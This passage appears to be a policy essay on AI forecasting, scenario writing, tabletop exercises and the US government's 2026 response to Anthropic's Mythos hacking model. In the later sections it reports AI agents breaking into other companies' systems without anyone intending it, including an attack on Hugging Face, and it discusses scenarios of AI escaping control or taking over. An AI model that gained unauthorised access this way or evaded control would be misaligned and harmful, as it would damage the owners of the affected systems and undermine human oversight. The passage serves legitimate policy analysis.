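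That conclusion would be too harsh, because a forecaster who learns something new should change the date. The median of a forecast like the invented one above also moves later if the forecaster learns only that AGI hasn't happened yet. If 2027 ends without AGI, the remaining years account for 65% of the original probability. The chance for 2028 becomes 16/65, or about 25%, and the running total passes 50% only in 2030, so the median moves from 2028 to 2030.

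This doesn't excuse every revision. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later several times in a row between January 2025 and January 2026. If he could have foreseen the next delay, he should have included it already. A surprise that had less than a 4% chance under the model also suggests that the model's range was too narrow. Both are reasons to widen the range around the new date too, and 2027 may prove as misleading in November 2026 as it was in April 2025.

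Officials would do better to ask how likely AGI is by a date that matters to their plans. Kokotajlo's estimate for the end of 2027 was about 20% in early 2026, and in November the authors' estimates ranged from 35% to 65%. That is a large increase, but even a 20% chance justifies preparing, whereas describing AGI first as "postponed" and then as due "next year" seems to call for opposite policies. A ministry that needs 18 months to set up a testing programme can't wait for forecasters to settle on a year.

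Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. An official can likewise accept that AI is doing more and more of the work of AI research without accepting any particular date for superintelligence. Naming the scenario *AI 2027* made this harder. Kokotajlo has protested in replies to readers that "we don't know when AGI was coming" had always been the position of the scenario's authors. One reader answered that the number had become their claim to fame.

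### Writing a story in which a policy works

*AI 2027* was a prediction, and its authors said it was not a recommendation. In July 2026 they published a recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Its main proposal, according to Axios' *First look*, is an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify. Companies in several countries would develop AI gradually and share nearly everything except the models themselves, so that outsiders could check their work. The year in this title is a target, but readers may again take it for a forecast.

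Lifland says they wrote a scenario because it forced them to decide what the rules would have to be and what each country would try to do about them. The project calls this "scenario scrutiny" and says anybody with a policy for advanced AI should write a concrete story in which it works, then look for where the story stops being believable. A discussion on the AI Futures Project blog suggests that it should count against a plan if it works only when a major player acts against its own incentives, unless there is a good argument that the player will.

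The *AI 2027* team tried for some time to write a happy ending in which making AI safe took longer than two or three months. They couldn't find a version in which governments plausibly held back for that long, so they settled for an ending in which people were lucky, which is less informative about the policy than the failed drafts were.

The same exercise could help the official considering a rule on synthetic DNA. In the story, the rule takes effect, and the man with the grievance places his order. A British supplier refuses it, so he tries one abroad, and the author has to decide whether customs officers would notice a small tube in the post. If they wouldn't, the rule needs an import provision.

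Scrutiny of this kind can expose a missing step, but it can't show that the policy will probably work. Someone who has just written a persuasive account of success is much like Tetlock's experts, who judged each future more probable as they imagined it. One reader of the blog objected that stories tend to assume somebody has the authority to order a pause and enforce it, when that may be the hardest part. Others asked how any of this would reach people in power. Kokotajlo replied that being right came first, explaining the ideas to a wide audience second, and targeting powerful groups "maybe third". He told Axios that recommending the right policy was worthwhile even if the audience probably wouldn't listen.

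### Playing the scenario

Officials can also act out a scenario in a tabletop exercise, where players take roles such as the president, the head of an AI company or a foreign leader, and decide what to do as a referee moves events forward. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 of these exercises when they wrote *AI 2027*. Because players have to respond to each other's choices, they may discover obstacles that a single author would overlook, such as two agencies each expecting the other to act, or nobody knowing who can order a company to shut down a system.

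The 25 exercises helped shape the plot of AI 2027, but they don't show how playing affects an official's beliefs. A player who loses control of the AI in a game might well leave more worried. But the referee decided beforehand that the AI would be dangerous, so how often it escapes in play is no guide to how often it would in reality.

Organisers could check what an exercise teaches by questioning players before the game, straight after it and six months later. They would ask how likely a few dated events are and what the player would do first in a crisis. A player who still knew after six months which agency to call would have gained something useful, even if their estimate of the danger had returned to its original level.

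## Claude Mythos, a capability shown to officials in 2026

When Vice President Vance discussed *AI 2027* in May 2025, he worried mainly about China and made no commitments. Less than a year later, a White House briefing on what AI could already do helped alarm him, and he raised his concerns with the heads of the biggest AI companies. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, caused most of the alarm. The model could find unknown flaws in widely used software and work out how to exploit them, with little human help.

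AI improved a great deal in the eleven months between Vance's two reactions, so comparing them isn't a fair test of a scenario against a demonstration. But the Mythos episode is much better documented than the test tubes of 2023, and eight months is long enough to see which reactions lasted.

### The administration before Mythos

In February 2025, weeks after President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column whose author's fiancé works at Anthropic, collects similar remarks from that year. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". The Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of its AI testing body, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said innovators would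 "no longer be limited by these standards".

The administration's policies matched its language. Its July 2025 AI plan prioritized deregulation (Semafor, *Trump's new AI plan prioritizes deregulation*, 2025), and a December executive order sought to limit state AI laws (SiliconANGLE, *Trump pushes back against states regulating AI with executive order*, 2025). On 20 March 2026, 18 days before Anthropic announced Mythos, the White House published a framework for legislation that would give companies largely free rein. According to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*, the framework also called for agencies to have the technical capacity to understand the most advanced models and any national security risks. So officials already had some interest in the subject.

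Anthropic was an unlikely company to win this administration over. It had refused to allow the military "all lawful uses" of its models because it wanted limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring it a "supply chain risk", and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Fortune (2026) reports that a judge blocked Trump's instruction in March, but the company and the government were still in court when Mythos came out.

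### Alarm in April

Accounts differ on when Vance spoke to the companies. *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Varghese, 2026) puts the call a week before the release. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes an April call that followed the White House briefing. The lists of participants overlap but aren't the same, so there may have been two calls. If the earlier date is right, Vance was acting on private information rather than headlines, which is plausible because Anthropic said it had been discussing the model's capabilities with the government.

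Vance warned the executives that such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants through cyberattacks that local governments weren't equipped to handle. His warning outlined a scenario, with victims and a mechanism, based on a capability that already existed. None of the reports of the call mentions a probability.

Instead of releasing Mythos to the public, Anthropic gave access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft and Google, so that they could fix important software before other developers had similar models. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of several of the largest US banks. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that the two officials wanted to make sure the banks knew of the danger and were taking precautions.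 The officials arranged the meeting at short notice, though many of the bankers were already in Washington for another event.

Concern spread to other countries within days. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, named Mythos as a cybersecurity risk in a speech on 15 April, and Canada's finance minister called it an "unknown unknown", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*. Neither man was involved in the Trump administration's internal quarrels, so the alarm wasn't limited to Washington. Their reactions are weak evidence about the model itself, because few people had used it and most regulators probably knew only what Anthropic had told them.

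On 17 April Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A Trump adviser told Axios that Wiles's task was to listen to Amodei and judge how much of the story was nonsense (*Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*). When reporters asked Trump about the meeting that day, he answered "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). He may have been pretending not to know, but nothing in these accounts shows that he attended a briefing or demonstration.

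### A review like the one for medicines

By early May the White House was considering an executive order that would create formal oversight of the most advanced models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the process to how the Food and Drug Administration clears new drugs. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that other officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to be able to block their release. On 5 May, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department early access for security reviews, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

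Anthropic wanted to expand access to Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120, but the White House opposed this on security grounds. The concern was reasonable, because TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reports that unauthorised users had already reached the model through an outside vendor.

Platformer attributed the change in attitude to Mythos. That is mostly convincing as an explanation for the speed of the change, since the White House had published its deregulatory framework only six weeks before, but less convincing as an explanation for every proposal under discussion. One proposal was for the Pentagon to test the safety of AI before federal, state and local governments used it. A source told Axios (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*) that officials had been working on this before Mythos came out. Mythos may have helped such plans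 along without prompting them.

Some officials and congressional aides thought the White House was overreacting. Sacks said in April that people should "take this seriously", but later complained that they were treating Mythos like "some existential threat". He thought it wasn't one, as long as everyone used AI tools to strengthen their defences.

Sacks and Vance seem to have agreed about what the model could do, but they disagreed about whether defenders would repair software flaws before attackers found them. A large bank can use Mythos to search its own software and has staff to install the repairs, but a small town's water plant may have neither the model nor the staff. A survey of how long water plants take to install repairs would have helped settle the disagreement, but another demonstration of Mythos finding a flaw could not have settled it.

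### What legislators saw and said

In June Anthropic gave a closed demonstration to Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee. The News International's *It's scary* (2026) reports that Mythos, on Anthropic's instructions, found a weakness in a banking system and used it to take out customers' money. It then found the same flaw again and repaired it.

Garbarino came out of the demonstration saying "it's scary". He also said, "I say act, but I don't know what the answer is", and estimated that 95% of his colleagues didn't understand what was going on. He praised Trump's June order on AI and cybersecurity and backed a proposed federal framework from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Unlike the British parliamentarian who feared people would "go home very aware" and do nothing, he had existing proposals to support. The demonstration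 clearly got his attention, but without a record of his earlier views, it's impossible to tell whether it changed his mind about either proposal.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, gave an even more alarming account, saying that Mythos had broken into classified systems. Some experts thought the threat was overstated. To judge this claim, an official would need to know how much access the model had at the start, how much people helped it and whether anyone was trying to keep it out. A model that gets into a guarded network from outside is much more dangerous than one that finds flaws in code its operators have given it. The public can't easily check this when the systems are secret.

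### What a developer's demonstration can prove

A successful demonstration is very good evidence that something is possible. Before April, an official could reasonably have doubted that an AI model could find a flaw in a banking system and use it to take money. Garbarino had much less reason to doubt this after seeing it happen.

A demonstration is poor evidence of how often the model succeeds, because the developer chooses what to show. Suppose a model can break into only 5% of the systems it tries, and the company tests it on 20 before the meeting. The model has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of breaking into at least one. If the company shows only that success, the audience sees the same thing as if the model had broken into all 20. There's no sign that Anthropic chose its example this way, but a single success can't rule it out.

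A low success rate would be less reassuring for cyberattacks than it was for biological weapons. Each attempt to make a virus takes weeks of laboratory work, while a criminal with a model like Mythos could attack thousands of systems and would need only a few to be vulnerable. Officials were right to take even an occasional success seriously, but they still needed to know what each attempt would cost, how many attackers would get such a model and how many targets would have been patched by then.

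Some outsiders could check the central claim. According to Axios, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos's capabilities, so evidence of the danger no longer came from one company alone. Platformer reports that the National Security Agency used Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, which meant the agency could choose its own targets and count the failures itself. But in April the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the government's lead civilian cyber agency, still had no access to the model and couldn't check the warnings that Vance and Bessent were passing on.

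Forecasts of what would come next were harder to check. Chris McGuire, who worked on Biden's National Security Council, told GZERO Media that Anthropic would have a model twice as powerful as Mythos in four months and eight times as powerful in a year. Without a definition of "powerful", nobody can say whether he was right. He could instead have predicted what share of a fixed set of systems the best model would break into by a given date.

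### The charge that Anthropic was buying influence

Some people suspected Anthropic's motives from the start. Fortune reports that industry experts asked whether the company's claims were a marketing ploy. One US official told Axios, "They're using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government," and said it was working.

Anthropic gained from the episode. Two months after the Pentagon effectively blacklisted the company, the White House was developing guidance to let agencies use its new models. Another official said every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use them. The company also favours federal rules, and it has given money to a political group co-led by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who campaigns for stronger rules. Carson, who is not a neutral judge, called the administration's shift "a promising step".

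Anthropic didn't directly address the charge in its public reply. A spokesperson described the meeting with Wiles and Bessent as a productive discussion of shared priorities, including cybersecurity, America's lead in AI and AI safety. The company said it limited access because a wide release could expose hidden flaws in other people's software. Limiting access cost it sales, at least for a time. The publicity also brought controls the company didn't want, such as the White House's opposition to expanding access.

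Both explanations may be true, since a company can gain influence by giving an accurate warning. An official who suspects the company's motives should ask what it left out of the demonstration and who else has tested the model. Once a competitor has built a model that does the same thing, the company's motives are a weak reason to reject its central claim.

### What remained by December

The proposal for a formal review lasted only a few weeks. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May, with technology executives attending. The draft asked developers to voluntarily submit models for review up to 90 days before release. He cancelled the signing, and the South China Morning Post quoted him saying he "didn't like certain aspects" and thought the order could have been "a blocker".

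On 2 June Trump signed a softer version of the order, which cut the 90 days to 30. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from a Washington policy institute, argues that Mythos had changed the administration's overall approach very little. Early access remained voluntary, and most major developers already had testing agreements with the Commerce Department. The analysis also criticises the order for having the Treasury lead a new clearinghouse that coordinates finding and fixing software flaws, while offices with more technical expertise only advise it.

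CSIS is right that the order fell far short of the licensing Hassett had described. But it included useful measures that the framework of 20 March lacked, including the clearinghouse and a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. These respond fairly directly to what Mythos could do. If the main danger is that attackers will find flaws before defenders repair them, speeding up repairs is a sensible policy even for a government that dislikes regulation.

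The administration's later steps followed much the same pattern.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Three more companies agree to early government testing | No |
| 2 June | Order invites developers to give up to 30 days' early access | No |
| 12 June | Government suspends foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models | Yes, but temporary |
| 29 September | Companies sign an accord on auditors and internal controls | No |
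| 3 December | Companies agree deadlines for the accord | No |

The June suspension shows that the administration was willing to coerce one company without writing a rule for all of them. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by August the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures, while legislators attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc".

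In September Trump turned against warnings about AI in general. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) quotes him on 13 September blaming "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

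Trump signed the accord fifteen days later. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies promised to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intend. They also promised to work to stop their systems from hacking or accessing other systems in unintended ways. Trump called the accord "a form of protection".

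Trump then set up a task force to carry on the work. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, says it is led by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. In December the task force agreed on deadlines with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December each company should have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

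Scott Kupor, one of the task force's vice chairs, thinks this arrangement is stronger than it looks. He and other officials argue that outside audits and direct reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). Kupor also argues that fixed rules would quickly become obsolete, and he may be right, since April's models had stronger successors by autumn. But a company under a voluntary accord can choose a lenient auditor or a narrow audit, and the published dates do not prevent this.

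Concern seems to have lasted longer among some of the officials who dealt with Mythos directly than it did with the president. Curi reports that in October Bessent and Wiles were still privately encouraging some oversight, including the voluntary reviews, which the government had by then used for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Seeing the evidence firsthand may have had a lasting effect on them, but Bessent may also have stayed concerned because worrying about banks is part of a treasury secretary's job.

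### Why policy moved, and why it didn't move far

In July OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported that their agents hacked into other companies' systems. The July attack came too late to have caused the shift in April and May, which leaves Mythos as the best explanation. But by September Mythos was five months old and the White House had already dropped the strongest of the ideas it inspired, so something else must have contributed a good deal to the accord.

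The real incidents over the summer are the most likely explanation for the accord. It covers AI systems that get into other systems when nobody intended it, as happened in those incidents. Mythos, as Anthropic described it, exploited flaws when a user told it to, so officials responding to Mythos alone would more likely have written about criminals misusing a model.

Resignations and appeals from the industry probably mattered too, though Trump's immediate reaction was hostile. In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and publicly warned of world-ending consequences if the technology escaped control. Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026) report in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* that Amodei, Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis then backed a coordinated slowdown. Sacks and others said Coxon had coordinated with nonprofit groups that Republicans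 distrust, which Coxon denied.

Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, describes how Trump presented the warnings as another elite conspiracy against him, like climate change and the Russia investigation. He also asked why the leaders of an industry would call for rules that could ruin it. A legislator who first heard about AI risk that week may have learned mainly which party was expected to believe in it. A private demonstration largely avoids this problem with public campaigns.

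Public opinion gave the White House a reason to show it was acting on AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI down. Republicans also faced anger about data centres before the midterm elections on 3 November. The accord, five weeks before the vote, let Trump offer reassurance without a law. But the administration spent December, after the election, agreeing deadlines, which suggests that votes weren't its only motive.

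The companies' influence helps explain why everything stayed voluntary. Technology executives had opposed the May draft. In 2025, AI executives and investors were also among the largest individual donors to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave it $25 million. But by September several company heads were asking for more government action than they got, so lobbying can't be the whole explanation.

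Competition with China can explain why policy never moved far, but not why it moved in April or September, because the concern was constant. Trump cited China when he rejected a slowdown, and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Mythos could be used to argue for or against a slowdown. GZERO Media cites an estimate that Chinese language models were about seven months behind, which gave American companies some room to hold a model back while others repaired their software. An official who expected China to catch up sooner would want to use that time differently.

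The evidence from China is mixed on the separate question of whether safety reviews would make America lose its lead. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that China's rules on testing before release at first left some companies waiting months for approval and drove others out of generative AI. China's leading companies still closed much of the gap with American ones, though they might have done so faster without the rules.

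### From hacking to other dangers

A demonstration of hacking could make officials take every warning about AI more seriously, or only warnings about hacking. Congress showed early signs of the wider effect. At a House roundtable on 16 April, nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos, many members expressed worry about the model, but the discussion also covered jobs, faked pornography, energy use and AI that might refuse military orders (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). Eli Crane, a Republican, asked the witnesses whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction".

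One witness, Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered that he didn't think AI would kill everyone but that the government should seriously fund safety research. Most of the members' concerns had little to do with software flaws, and the members may well have had them before April. Raja Krishnamoorthi had shown his colleagues a clip of humanity fighting machines almost a year earlier. Mythos gave legislators an occasion to voice such worries, but that doesn't show that it caused them.

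The White House's concern stayed much closer to what officials had seen. The June order dealt with cybersecurity. In September Trump rejected takeover warnings outright, yet in the same series of posts he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. It is consistent to believe that a model can rob a bank and that machines won't conquer the world. A demonstration supported the concern about bank robbery, while the concern about takeover still depended on an argument about the future.

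Amodei tried to connect the two in his September essay. After the attack on Hugging Face, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars or more in damage. His scenario builds on a real event and has a timeframe, but he gave no probability. Officials would also have to judge the hardest step for themselves, from agents that break into one company to agents that nobody can remove from millions of computers.

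The accord moved slightly toward Amodei's position, because it treats the AI itself as a possible intruder. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the December commitment to monitor "the alignment of models around critical areas", so that they don't get into digital or technical systems unexpectedly. At the same meeting, the companies and officials discussed recent AI discoveries about cryptography, another threat to computer security. "Model safety" could also cover help with biological weapons or a wider loss of control, but the danger the White House spelled out was unauthorised access to computers.
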